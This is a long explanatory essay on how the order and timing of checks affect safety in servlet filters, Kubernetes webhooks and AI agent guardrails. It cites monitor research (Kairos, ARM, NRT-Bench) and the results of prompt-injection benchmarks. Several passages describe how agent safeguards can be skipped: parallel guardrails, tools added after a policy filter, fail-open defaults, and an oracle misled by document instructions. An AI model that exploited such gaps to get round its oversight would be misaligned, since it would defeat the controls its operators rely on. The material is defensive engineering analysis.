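In Java web applications, a servlet is code that answers requests, and a filter is middleware that runs before it. Developers can declare filters in the configuration file `web.xml` or with an annotation, which is a label in the filter's source code.

On Stack Overflow, siva636 noted that servlet filters declared in `web.xml` run in the order in which the file defines them, and asked how to find the order of filters declared by annotation. The leading answer was that the annotation can't set the order. Jakarta EE maintains the standard, and its *Annotation Interface WebFilter* lists settings for a filter's name, the addresses it applies to and its icons, but none for its position in the order.

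The shop might have one filter that checks the customer's login and another that returns saved copies of order pages. If a developer moves both declarations from `web.xml` into annotations, the server may run the saved-page filter first. Saved pages would then skip the login check, as with the cache plugin in ADK. The order used by one server is weak evidence of the order another will use.

According to the Stack Overflow answer, developers can compromise by using the annotations only to name the filters and listing those names in `web.xml` in the desired order. Reviewers can then read the sequence in one place.

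The standard's writers have long known about the problem. According to version 3.0 of the specification, as quoted on a JBoss mailing list, listeners (functions that respond to events such as the application starting) were called in random order in earlier versions. Version 3.0 gave them a defined order because an application's settings could now come from several files in different places. It also introduced the filter annotation.

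The ordering of filters remained unsettled. Thomas (2020), in *@Priority for ServletContainerInitializer*, called filters "a particularly hard problem" when replying to colleagues who were debating priority numbers for start-up code. One of them, Greg Wilkins, had complained that they couldn't even define filter ordering clearly. Another, David Blevins, pointed out that if one author picks 100 and the next picks 101, nobody can place a component between them. Blevins preferred decimal numbers, which would leave room for a new component, but its author still wouldn't know where the other components belong.

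### Changing and validating in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs packaged in containers across many machines. It groups containers into units called pods, and creating or changing a pod requires a request to a central server. Before accepting the request, the server can send it to outside programs called admission webhooks for inspection. Mutating webhooks can change the request, while validating webhooks can only accept or refuse it.

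According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, all mutating webhooks finish before any validating webhook starts. The validating webhooks then run in parallel. None of them can alter what another inspects, so their order doesn't affect the result.

The same guidance advises against relying on any order among mutating webhooks. According to Kubernetes (2018), however, the server sorts them by name, and a Kubernetes change note says this was done to make the sequence predictable. An administrator could therefore move a webhook by renaming it. But the order isn't guaranteed, and the server may now rearrange some webhooks when it runs them again.

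The option to run them again was added because of a fault in a security control. In *v1.10 AlwaysPullImages admission control order breaks MutatingAdmissionWebhook functionality like Istio*, billpratt (2018) reported that pods were failing to start. AlwaysPullImages, a built-in control, makes a machine fetch a container's image (its packaged software) each time instead of reusing a stored copy. A maintainer explained in the discussion that nothing else at the time could limit a pod's image credentials to that pod. Istio, which manages traffic between services, has a webhook that adds a helper container to each pod.

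In version 1.9, administrators could place the control after the webhooks. Version 1.10 hard-coded the order so that the control ran before them. The control changed the setting on the containers already in the pod, and then Istio's webhook added a container with a different setting. The server rejected the pod because the final validation still required the control's setting on every container.

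The bad order was therefore visible at once, and no unchecked container ran. But billpratt found that turning AlwaysPullImages off seemed to fix Istio, so an administrator in a hurry might well have left the control off.

Version 1.15 fixed the fault in 2019, about a year after the report. Kubernetes' *KEP-492* (2019), the design document, adds a second pass. If a webhook changes the request during the first pass, the server reruns the built-in mutating controls, so AlwaysPullImages runs again after Istio. Webhooks run in the second pass only if their configuration sets `reinvocationPolicy` to `IfNeeded`; the default is `Never`.

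The default can affect a security setting. For example, the shop might have a webhook, `set-user`, that makes every container run under an ordinary account instead of the administrator's, while a supplier's webhook, `add-logger`, adds a container for collecting logs.

1. `set-user` runs first and changes the account for the shop's own container.
2. `add-logger` adds its container, which has no account setting.
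3. Under `Never`, the server doesn't call `set-user` again, and the logging container may run as administrator. Under `IfNeeded`, `set-user` runs a second time and corrects it.
4. A validating webhook that requires an ordinary account would refuse the pod under `Never` and accept it under `IfNeeded`.

If `add-logger` had run first, `set-user` would have changed both containers on the first pass, and nobody would have learned that the result depended on the order.

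Running a webhook again may not catch every change. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* doesn't guarantee another call if the extra calls lead to further changes. *KEP-492* acknowledges that webhooks reacting to each other's changes could need more than two passes, but considers one repeat enough for the webhooks in use at the time. A webhook must also work correctly on an object it has already changed. For example, one that adds a helper container with the current time in its name would add a second container on the second pass.

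For these reasons, Kubernetes recommends a validating check on the finished request. With that check in place, Kubernetes also advises letting mutating webhooks fail open, so that an outage in one of them doesn't block requests that already comply. Without the check, failing open would let a request through unchanged whenever `set-user` was down.

The separate phases determine when a validating webhook runs, but the webhook still checks only the requests that match its configuration. *KEP-492* warns administrators not to use labels on objects to select the requests for a mandatory check, because users may be able to set those labels themselves and skip the check.

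With audit logging on, the server can record the round and position of each call to a mutating webhook, and whether that call changed anything, so operators can at least reconstruct the order afterwards.

### Leaving the order open or declaring it

Leaving the order open spares plugin authors from having to coordinate. A site with 20 plugins has 190 pairs, and in most pairs neither plugin touches anything the other uses. Requiring a decision about every pair would waste much effort, and the authors may not know that the other plugins exist.

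*KEP-3962* (2023), a Kubernetes proposal for mutating policies that run inside the server, compares deliberately random ordering with sorting by name. Random ordering encourages policy authors to write changes that work in any sequence, but the final result may differ between requests. Sorting by name is repeatable, but it gives users what the proposal calls a "hacky way" to force an order.

Running plugins in random order is more useful for testing a security check than for running it on a live site. If the shop's two text plugins ran in a random order for each page, a ten-page test would miss the bad order only about once in a thousand attempts, as long as it checked for the supplier's email address on the finished pages. On the live site, the same setting would leave about half the supplier's notes unscreened.

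Plugins can instead declare which others they must run before or after. Wilkins argued for this in the servlet discussion because setting priorities on a single scale requires knowing every component, while the person installing a few of them often knows only how those few relate. A few declarations can be enough. For example, five plugins can run in 120 different orders. If the screening plugin declares that it must run after the other four, 24 orders remain, and all of them are safe without anyone having to rank the other four.

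Kubernetes' maintainers considered but did not adopt before-and-after declarations for webhooks. In the discussion of billpratt's report, they objected that the resulting graph would be hard to debug, and that a configuration copied to another installation might name webhooks that didn't exist there. Declarations also can't resolve a cycle in which each webhook reacts to another's change. One maintainer said that "everyone wants to be at the very end", and two plugins that each declare themselves last have no valid order.

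Both groups also found that a single plugin may need two positions. Thomas gave the example of a package with two components, one that has to run before another package's component and one that has to run after it, and suggested splitting the first package in two. A Kubernetes maintainer cited the same need for very small plugins as a reason against manual ordering.

The disagreement is probably due largely to who assembles the software. One team usually assembles a servlet application and can name all its filters, so declarations, or simply a list in `web.xml`, are practical. Kubernetes administrators install webhooks from many suppliers at different times, and a declaration can't name a webhook that will be installed later. The shop's screening plugin has the same weakness, since it names only four plugins and a fifth could add text.

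A declaration's usefulness also depends on what the platform does when the declaration can't be met. If a plugin is declared to run after `content-screen` but `content-screen` isn't installed, the platform could ignore the declaration or refuse to start, as some agent guardrails do when a dependency is missing. Ignoring the declaration is convenient for optional features, but if the missing plugin is a safety check, the check would be skipped silently.

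Kubernetes avoids much of this problem for checks that only accept or refuse a request, because it runs validating webhooks in a separate phase after all the mutating ones. Mutating webhooks can be written independently of one another, and a validating webhook doesn't need to name them to run after them. WordPress filters have no separate phases, because the function that screens the text and the function that adds to it are the same kind of hook.

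## Checks that run at the wrong time

A validating webhook in Kubernetes inspects a finished request, and the server waits for its answer. Many checks in agent frameworks lack one of these guarantees. A check may run at the same time as the action it should guard, or start before the thing it inspects is complete. It may run only if an earlier step ended normally, or take so long that the software proceeds without it. Reviewers can easily miss these faults because the check is often in a sensible place in the code.

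### A guardrail that runs beside the agent

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the `runInParallel` setting controls when an input guardrail runs. It is on by default, so the SDK starts the guardrail and the agent together. The guardrail is often a small language model that reads the customer's message, and running it alongside the main model adds little or no delay. If the guardrail finds a violation, the SDK raises an error and halts the run. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tokens or run tools by then.

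The shop's developer turned this default off for her three agents. Suppose she had left it on, with a single support agent that can pay refunds. The fraud guardrail takes 800 milliseconds (ms), the model requests a refund after 500 ms, and the payment company needs another 200 ms to pay it. A fraudulent message arrives:

| Time | Parallel (the default) | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | guardrail and model start | guardrail starts |
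| 500 ms | model requests a refund, and the tool starts | guardrail still running |
| 700 ms | the payment company pays | guardrail still running |
| 800 ms | guardrail trips, and the SDK halts the run | guardrail trips, and the model never starts |

In parallel mode, the refund is paid 100 ms before the guardrail correctly rejects the request. The log still records a fraudulent request as caught, so anyone counting the guardrail's refusals would count this refund as prevented, an error that a silently skipped check would not cause.

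For honest customers, blocking only adds delay. If the model needs 500 ms after the payment to write its reply, the customer gets it after 1,200 ms in parallel mode and 2,000 ms in blocking mode. OpenAI recommends parallel guardrails where low latency matters more than avoiding work that may be discarded, and blocking ones where the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high. The parallel default is reasonable for an agent that only answers questions about opening hours, but probably not for one that pays refunds.

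The result also depends on how fast each part runs. If the guardrail usually answers in 300 ms, it trips before the model can request a tool, and the developer's tests all pass. When the guardrail's server slows to 800 ms on a busy day, fraudulent refunds go out even though nobody has changed the code or the settings. In the coverage graph, every path to the refund must therefore pass through the guardrail's verdict, not just its start.

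The developer can also protect the refund without delaying everything else. The £200 limit and human approval come just before the tool runs, so either would work even with a parallel input guardrail. She could also write the refund tool to wait for the fraud verdict. The tool would then start at 800 ms, and an honest customer would get the reply after 1,500 ms, half a second sooner than with blocking.

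Guardrails can also check a reply either while it streams or before the user sees any of it. OpenAI's *Examples*, written for a separate guardrails library, calls the first option "fast" and the second "slow". If the first line of a streamed reply contains a stranger's address, the user has already received it when a guardrail trips on the second line.

### A policy applied before the tool list was complete

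An agent framework usually gives the model a list of tools it may request, and an operator's policy can remove some of them first. According to OSV's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.20 could add bundled tools to the list after the policy had filtered it. These tools used MCP or the Language Server Protocol (LSP), a standard through which editors get information about code, and they could stay available even if the policy would have denied them.

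Suppose the shop's policy forbids any tool that sends email. OpenClaw starts with ten core tools, and the policy removes two, including the one for email. OpenClaw then adds three tools from a bundled marketing service, one of which sends newsletters. The model receives 11 tools and can still send email. An operator who tested the policy by asking for the core email tool would have found it missing.

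The gap affected several policies, including lists of allowed and denied tools, rules reserving some tools for the owner, and restrictions on sandboxes and subagents. OpenClaw now applies a final policy pass to the bundled tools before merging them with the rest. The fix covers both ordinary runs and compaction, in which an agent condenses a long conversation to free up space.

OSV rates the flaw 4.8 under CVSS 4.0, and GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) rates it 5.2 under CVSS 3.1, both medium severity. The flaw affected only installations that had a bundled source of tools and a policy that should have restricted those tools. It didn't let an outsider take over the gateway.

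The repair works as long as no more tools are added to the list after the merge. If a later release adds another source of tools, its developers must remember to apply the policy to those tools too. A check in the dispatcher doesn't depend on this because it inspects each tool when the model requests it, regardless of when the tool was added to the list.

### Checks that need a normal ending

Google's ADK has a callback that runs after an agent finishes. Google suggests it for clean-up, logging and validation of the completed run, but ADK calls it only if the agent's main code completes successfully. ADK doesn't call it when an earlier callback has short-circuited the agent by supplying the answer itself. In the Python version, code can also end a run early by setting `end_invocation`, and then the outcome depends on the run mode. The documented behaviour differs between `run_async`, the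 ordinary mode, and `run_live`, which handles live conversations such as voice calls:

| How the agent's run ends | After-agent callback in `run_async` | After-agent callback in `run_live` |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes normally | runs | runs |
| A before-agent callback supplies the answer | doesn't run | doesn't run |
| Code sets `end_invocation` during the run | doesn't run | runs |

The shop might use this callback to compare each refund with the customer's order. If the refund tool sets `end_invocation` after paying because there is nothing left to do, the comparison never runs for refunds in the chat window, which it was written to check. It still runs on the phone line, so a developer who tested only phone calls would miss the problem.

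The after-agent callback also runs too late to withhold a reply. ADK adds what the callback returns as another event after the agent's output and can't use it to replace that output. Google directs developers who want to change a model's response to the after-model callback. The after-agent callback is therefore better suited to logging and alerts than to prevention, and logs that must include runs that ended early have to be written elsewhere.

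Some coding agents have separate hooks for success and failure. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists `PostToolUse` for tool calls that succeed and `PostToolUseFailure` for those that fail. `Stop` runs when Claude finishes responding, and `StopFailure` runs when an API error ends the turn. The *Hooks* documentation for Cursor, another coding agent, describes the same split for tool calls and counts a timeout as a failure.

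A tool call can take effect even if the framework records it as a failure. For example, a payment company may pay a refund, but its confirmation may arrive after the tool has timed out. An audit script attached only to the success hook would miss the payment, and the agent might try to pay again. Attaching the script to the failure hook as well covers this case.

Cursor also documents hooks that start too late. Its cloud agents sometimes begin in a read-only environment, where hooks don't run. The agent can't change anything there, but a hook meant to keep it from reading customer records wouldn't stop it. Cursor leaves its session-start hook out of cloud agents because it would run only after the first write.

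### When the software stops waiting

When a check takes too long, the software must either go ahead or stop, and vendors have chosen different defaults. If a Cursor hook crashes, times out or returns unreadable output, the action proceeds unless the hook's author has set `failClosed`. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes a similar default for DefenseClaw, a security gateway for agents. If a hook can't reach the gateway, the tool runs and the hook prints a warning, but a stricter setting blocks the tool. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, by contrast, gives "deny" as the default when the guard fails. OpenAI tells developers of authorized cybersecurity agents to fail closed if a review times out.

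*Fail-Closed*, by timetobuildbob, describes a changed default in an agent called gptme. When a request for permission to run a tool caused an error, gptme used to run the tool anyway, but it now refuses to run it.

The argument for failing open is that most requests are legitimate. Suppose the shop's fraud check times out on 100 of its 10,000 daily refund requests. One of those 100 should be refused, the average refund is £50, and it costs £2 in staff time to help an honest customer whom the software has turned away. Failing open would cost the shop £50 a day for the one bad refund, while failing closed would cost it £198 a day for helping the 99 honest customers.

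That calculation assumes that timeouts happen at random. If someone can cause them, or notices when the check is slow and sends requests then, the share of unchecked requests that are fraudulent will be far higher than the usual fraud rate. With these costs, failing closed becomes cheaper once about 4% of the requests that time out are fraudulent. If half of them were, failing open would cost £2,500 a day and failing closed £100.

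### An outage and an intrusion

Russian state-sponsored intruders reached a non-governmental organization's cloud storage and email after exploiting a login check that failed open. The organization used Duo, a Cisco product that asks for a second proof of identity at login. According to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, Duo's default on Windows was to let users in when it couldn't reach its server. The intruders, who already controlled an account, cut off that contact, which in effect disabled the second check for the organization's active accounts. The CyberWire's *CISA Alert AA22-074A* (2022) dates the first access to as early as May 2021, ten months before the public warning.

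CISA noted that any product of this type can fail open. Its joint advice with the FBI, as summarized by Infoblox, included reviewing configuration policies for this behaviour. The case is also relevant to the shop's calculation, because the attackers caused the outage and the logins that followed were not a random sample.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that its outage of 5 December 2025 began when engineers switched off an internal tool for testing firewall rules, using a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. The change exposed an old programming error in one version of its proxy, the software that handles visitors' requests. For about 25 minutes, nearly every request to the affected websites returned an error. The affected customers accounted for roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. TechInformed names the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anthropic's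 Claude.ai among the services that went down.

Those figures cover time and traffic, but Cloudflare's report gives no estimate of the money its customers lost. An unhandled error stopped the traffic, and no one had chosen to fail closed, but the effect on visitors was the same as if the firewall had deliberately blocked every request. Cloudflare said afterwards that it would replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in critical components, so that if a configuration file was corrupt, they would fall back to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it.

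Letting the traffic through would also have been risky. A critical flaw in React, a widely used web toolkit, had become public that week, and the engineers were working on the firewall that day to protect customers from it. If the firewall had failed open, those customers' sites would have stayed up but lost a layer of protection just when attackers had a new reason to probe them.

A coding agent can have the same kind of outage on a smaller scale. In *Agent Shell hard-locks*, jsolly (2026) reported that a fault inside Cursor kept hooks from starting. jsolly had set the hook on shell commands to fail closed, so the agent could no longer run shell commands, sometimes until the user reloaded the window. The error appeared 163 times in one session's log. Cursor's staff fixed the cause but advised keeping the strict setting because "the guard is the point". They also acknowledged that Cursor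 still treats its own failure to start a hook as a refusal.

If a check fails closed too often, users may bypass it by hand, with less logging than a planned fallback would have had. After an earlier Cloudflare outage, in November 2025, an expert quoted by Krebs on Security (2025) urged companies to ask which protections they had turned off or bypassed, for how long, and whether any emergency workarounds had become permanent.

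Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages. sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026) summarizes the preferred default as "fail stale", which means continuing with the last working configuration. This is sensible after a faulty update, but it doesn't help when a reviewer times out on a new refund, because there is no earlier verdict on that refund.

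### Holding the effect until the verdict arrives

A late safety check does less harm if the effects of an agent's action can be held until the check finishes. *Kairos*, the monitor on the boundary of an agent's sandbox, can release, refuse or defer an effect. When it defers an effect, the agent continues working as if the effect had happened, and the monitor decides later, before anything becomes irreversible.

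Kairos holds different kinds of effects in different ways. It applies a file change to a copy that only the agent can use. If a request would return only a report of success, as an order to pay a refund would, Kairos can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in answer. If the agent needs the real answer, as when it fetches a web page, Kairos has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it, and the agent waits.

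Kairos first applies the operator's policy. It refuses an effect that an explicit rule forbids, and releases one whose important values, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source, provided the destination may receive the data. It defers everything else to what the paper calls an oracle, which can be a person or, as in the experiments, a separate language model. The oracle can't override a policy refusal, and Kairos refuses the effect if the oracle fails or returns an unreadable answer.

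In the paper's example, an agent setting up a code project follows an online guide and installs a script that runs whenever someone saves a change to the project's history. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would break ordinary work. Kairos holds the new file in the copy and lets the agent continue. When the script runs, it tries to send out a private key, and the policy blocks it. The oracle then discards the script, based on evidence that a monitor would not have had if it had to decide when the agent wrote the file.

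The experiments used three sets of test tasks. AgentDojo plants hostile instructions in what the agent reads, AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, and in AutoDojo the attacker rewrites its instructions over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Test set | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Attacks that succeeded: Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence | Ordinary tasks completed: Kairos |
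|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

When the researchers made Kairos refuse everything the policy couldn't approve, instead of deferring to the oracle, it completed only 42.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, about half as many as with deferral, and did not stop a measurably larger share of attacks. On ordinary tasks, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, so the oracle had few to judge, and it wrongly refused only one.

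Deferral works less well when later steps depend on the held effect. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of AgentDyn's tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Tasks that continued past a single held effect kept 90% of their success rate, but those with two or more kept only 62%. The prototype can also hold only one group of effects at a time, so a new effect that needs holding forces a decision on the earlier ones, perhaps before the evidence needed to judge them has arrived.

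Kairos adds about 1.9 ms to each file operation and 1.2 ms to each permitted web request, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes. The request figure excludes the time a deferred request spends waiting for the oracle. The oracle's model calls also raised token use by 17.7% on ordinary tasks and 33.6% under attack.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The test sets simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers connected Kairos through an adapter that passed it each tool's name and arguments. A deployed monitor would observe only file operations and network requests. The security results are therefore better evidence of how well Kairos decides than of how well it would recognize a refund in a real agent's network traffic. The researchers ran each configuration once, and their main agents used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are far behind current models.

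An attacker can also try to manipulate the oracle, because it has to read the untrusted text behind a deferred effect. The attacks that still succeeded in AutoDojo exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's. Kairos can also lose track of where a value came from if the agent rewrites it. Both weaknesses can make the verdict wrong, but neither lets an effect out before a verdict, since that guarantee depends on the sandbox having no other exit.

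## Whether a design can make the order irrelevant

Most of the failures described so far would do no harm if the checks gave the same result in any order and on any route, and a design can come close to this. Checks that only approve or refuse can run in any order, provided that one refusal always stops the action. Checks that rewrite data need a fixed order. A checkpoint just before the action removes most of the dependence on routing, as long as every route to the action passes through it.

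### When one refusal is enough

Suppose the shop runs three checks on each refund: the £200 limit, the customer's login and a search for signs of fraud. Write 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let *c₁(r)*, *c₂(r)* and so on be the checks' verdicts on a request *r*. Under a "deny wins" rule, one refusal outweighs any number of approvals, so the combined verdict is a logical AND:

*D(r) = c₁(r) AND c₂(r) AND … AND cₙ(r)*

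Because *a* AND *b* equals *b* AND *a*, and grouping doesn't matter, swapping two neighbouring checks leaves the verdict unchanged. Repeated swaps can produce any order, so every order gives the same verdict. Only a refusal can safely end the chain early, because 0 AND *b* is always 0, while 1 AND *b* is *b*. Running a check twice doesn't change the verdict, because *a* AND *a* is *a*.

Order matters if an early approval can end the chain. Suppose a logged-in customer with a clean record requests £2,000, and only the limit check would refuse it. Under deny wins, all six possible orders of the three checks lead to refusal. If the chain ends at the first verdict, whether approval or refusal, only the two orders that start with the limit check lead to refusal, and the other four lead to payment. With ten checks, of which one would refuse, nine in ten orders would lead to payment.

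The proof also assumes that each verdict depends only on the request, which may not be true of a check that counts requests. Suppose the shop allows each customer five refund requests an hour. If the counter runs after the £200 limit and the chain stops at the first refusal, oversized requests never reach the counter, so a customer who makes five of them can still get a refund on a sixth, smaller request. If the counter runs first, it refuses the sixth. To make the order irrelevant, the shop would have to decide which requests count and record them separately from the chain.

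Finally, every check must return a verdict. If a check crashes and the software leaves it out of the AND, the result is the same as if nobody had installed that check.

### Conflicting hooks in Claude's SDK

Hooks, the first permission step in the Claude Agent SDK, follow a version of this rule. According to Anthropic, all the hooks that match a tool call run in parallel and may finish in any order, so developers should write each one to work independently. The four decisions a hook can return are, from highest to lowest priority, "deny", "defer", "ask" and "allow". "Defer" ends the turn so that the application can resume the call later.

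With four possible decisions, the combined result is the strictest decision instead of a simple AND, but the proof still works. The strictest of several decisions is the same in any order, just as the largest of several numbers is.

If a hook that guards tool calls times out, Claude Code blocks the call. If the hook crashes, the application receives a warning, but the call continues to the normal permission steps, where an allow rule may approve it. Developers can set `onFailure` to `"block"` (`on_failure` in Python) so that a crash also blocks the call. Even then, if a hook catches its own error and returns an empty object, Claude Code treats the result as no decision, so Anthropic tells developers to let errors propagate out of guard hooks.

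Hooks can also rewrite a call's input, and ranking the decisions doesn't determine which rewrite should apply. The input a hook returns replaces the whole original. If one hook corrects the order number and another shortens the customer's note, applying either version would lose the other hook's change. The shop can avoid this by putting both changes in one hook.

### Permits and forbids in Cedar

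Cedar, a policy language from AWS, builds deny wins into its rules for combining policies. As Cedar's documentation explains, each policy has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that specifies who may do what to which resource, and optional conditions. AWS states that the order of evaluation never affects the decision. A request succeeds if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does:

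*allowed = (P₁ OR P₂ OR …) AND NOT (F₁ OR F₂ OR …)*

OR is also independent of order, so rearranging the permits or the forbids changes nothing.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that Cedar conditions in AgentCore can refer to a tool's parameters. The shop could therefore permit its support agent to use the refund tool and forbid refunds above £200. A £150 refund would go through and a £400 refund would fail, whichever policy came first. Calls to a new tool for issuing store credit would be denied too, because Cedar denies anything that no policy permits. Under OpenAI's tool guardrails, the same new tool would start with no check.

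The drawback is that nobody can make an exception by adding a rule. In a first-match list, the shop could let managers refund up to £500 by placing an allow rule above the limit. In Cedar, another permit doesn't override the forbid, so someone must edit the forbid itself, perhaps with an `unless` clause for managers. This takes more coordination if different teams own the two policies, but nobody can remove the limit by accident while adding a permission.

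A Cedar forbid policy can still fail to block a request if the policy refers to information that the request lacks. This can cause an evaluation error, and the policy's refusal may then be missing from the result. The blog One Cloud Please suggests that developers consider overriding an approval if the response also reports evaluation errors.

A product that uses Cedar may not apply "deny wins" in every configuration. According to NVIDIA's *Writing Cedar policies for Permission Service*, a forbid overrides a permit "by default". NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* refers to a forbid that wins under "the configured evaluation priority", which suggests that an administrator can change the rule. Permission Service returns "skip" for requests in a batch that it didn't need to evaluate, so at least these omissions appear in the response.

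Under a deny-wins rule, false refusals also accumulate across checks. If each of ten checks wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent, the ten checks together refuse about 9.6%. Each new check therefore needs a low rate of false refusals, even if it looks harmless by itself.

### Checks that rewrite what they inspect

A redactor, which removes private details from text, can change the result of any check that runs after it. Suppose the shop has a redactor that removes card numbers and a check that rejects messages containing them. If the redactor runs first, the check finds no card number and approves the message, but if the check runs first, it rejects the message. Both orders are defensible, but the shop has to choose one.

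Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, lets developers run several guards in a chain. According to Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, when one guard replaces the text, later guards inspect the new version, and when a guard blocks, the chain ends. Suppose the shop's chain has a redactor and another company's moderation service, and a customer's message includes a card number.

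If the redactor runs first, the moderation company never receives the card number. But Pydantic AI saves the redacted message to the conversation history only if the whole chain finishes. If the moderation service blocks the message, the original stays in the history, including the card number. Pydantic suggests putting the redactor last when that matters, but the earlier checks then receive the original text.

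That advice seems to solve only part of the problem. If the moderation service runs first and blocks the message, the redactor never runs. A shop that must keep card numbers out of its records would have to redact blocked messages separately, whichever order it chose.

Two redactors can also interfere with each other. Pydantic AI's built-in redactor looks for international bank account numbers before card numbers so that it doesn't label a spaced account number as a card. Selecting only some of the patterns doesn't change this order. Two rewriting steps can safely swap places only if neither changes anything that the other reads or writes.

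Because order matters in these chains, Pydantic AI rejects guards passed as a Python set, which has no order. The error appears when the guardrail first runs, not when the developer creates it. An output guardrail first runs on the first final output, so a test that only starts the application would pass.

LangChain, another agent framework, has a more surprising order. LangChain's *Custom middleware* explains that hooks before a step run from first to last in the developer's list, while hooks after it run from last to first. Hooks that wrap a call nest inside one another, with the first in the list outermost. Suppose the list has two items, `log` and `redact`, and each acts both before and after the model call:

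| List | Customer's message in the log | Model's reply in the log |
|---|---|---|
| `[log, redact]` | original | redacted |
| `[redact, log]` | redacted | original |

Neither order keeps private details out of both log entries. LangChain advises placing critical middleware first, which here would protect the customer's message but not the reply. The developer can fix this by splitting the redactor in two, in the order `[redact_input, log, redact_output]`. `redact_input` then runs before `log` records the message, and `redact_output` runs before `log` records the reply.

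The order of wrapping hooks also determines how often a check runs when a tool call is retried. A check that wraps the retry hook runs once, however many times the hook calls the tool, while a check inside the retry hook runs before each attempt. If a refund request times out, the refund may already have gone through, and a check inside the retry hook can look for that payment before the next attempt.

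Running all the rewriting steps before any of the checks removes much of this complexity. Three rewriting steps and five approve-or-refuse checks can run in 40,320 possible orders. If the rewriting finishes first, only the order of those three steps can affect the verdict, which leaves six orders to consider. Kubernetes separates its mutating and validating webhooks in the same way.

### A fixed order in a simulated control room

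Some systems fix the order and reject incomplete configurations. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language-model agents operate a simulated nuclear power plant under attack. Its simulator has ten optional guardrail layers, which always run in the same order. It establishes a message's source before classifying the action, and classifies the action before applying the policy.

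The policy gate and the two-person rule also depend on the classifier. The gate uses the action's classification to find the right entry in its table, and the two-person rule uses it to decide whether a second approval is necessary. If someone enables either without the classifier, the simulator reports a configuration error at start-up, before any agent can act.

A lock that prevents anyone from suppressing certain alarms comes after the safety advisor, which is a language model. Lee and colleagues explain that this order keeps an overridden veto from authorizing a forbidden action. The lock's position matters because one of the earlier refusals can be reversed. If every refusal were final, the lock would work equally well anywhere in the chain.

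The paper's tables number some layers inconsistently, so a reader copying the order would need to be careful. For example, G1 is the policy gate in one table and the classifier in another.

A well-ordered stack also does not guarantee a safer agent. With all ten layers on, the share of attack sessions in which the plant lost a critical safety function fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4-mini but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rise is small enough to be chance, especially since the researchers used a single random seed, but the layers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 no measurable protection.

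### A checkpoint in front of the effect

The shop has four routes to a refund. If it attaches three checks to each route, developers have 12 connections to maintain, and every new route adds three more. If the same three checks run just before the call to the payment company, developers connect them only once, and a fifth route needs no new connections.

ARM, the proxy that stands between an agent and its tools, applies this idea to every tool call. *Causality Laundering* describes its four layers:

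1. Fixed limits refuse oversized arguments, text that looks like a password or key, and a tool whose input format has changed since its first use.
2. A record of where data came from shows whether the call relies on untrusted material.
3. Automatic rules, based on each tool's input format, restrict risky fields such as free-text notes.
4. The operator's own rules set limits on particular tools and values.

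ARM denies a call if any layer denies it, so the order of the layers has little effect on the verdict for a given call, though it can affect which reason appears in the log.

The order of the calls still matters, because after refusing a call, ARM treats the next one as possibly influenced by the refusal and can block that too. If ARM refused a £400 refund, the agent's next call might be a harmless lookup of the customer's purchase, and ARM could block it by mistake. The evaluation used three hand-built scenarios and didn't measure how often ARM makes this mistake.

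ARM assumes that no other route to the tools exists. The shop can make that assumption much safer by giving the payment company's key only to the proxy. The refund script on the agent's machine would then fail, as would a nightly job that called the payment company directly, which would be inconvenient, but someone would notice.

A tool guardrail may not be placed where it can check every effect. Pydantic lists three kinds of call that its tool guardrail never inspects: calls that produce the agent's structured output, calls that the framework hands back to the application to run, and built-in tools, such as web search, that run on the model provider's servers. The application has to check the calls handed back to it, but it can't place a check in front of a tool that runs on the provider's servers.

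### What enforcement at the tool call achieved

Two 2026 studies used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, to measure whether such checks help agents follow company policy. In the benchmark's airline tasks, the agent's instructions include the policy, but the tools carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation the policy forbids.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four small checks called gates. Each gate reads the proposed call and the airline's current records, applies one fixed rule, and either allows the call or refuses it and returns a reason. For example, one gate tests whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. The gates use no language model and change no records.

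An agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 29.6% of 250 runs without the gates and 42.0% with them. In 78% of the failures without the gates, the records were left wrong and no tool reported an error. A repeat with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gates also raised the share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks where at least one gate refused a call. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 was small enough to be due to chance. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the true gain could plausibly be close to zero.

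The gates varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared their refusals with the correct solutions:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 |

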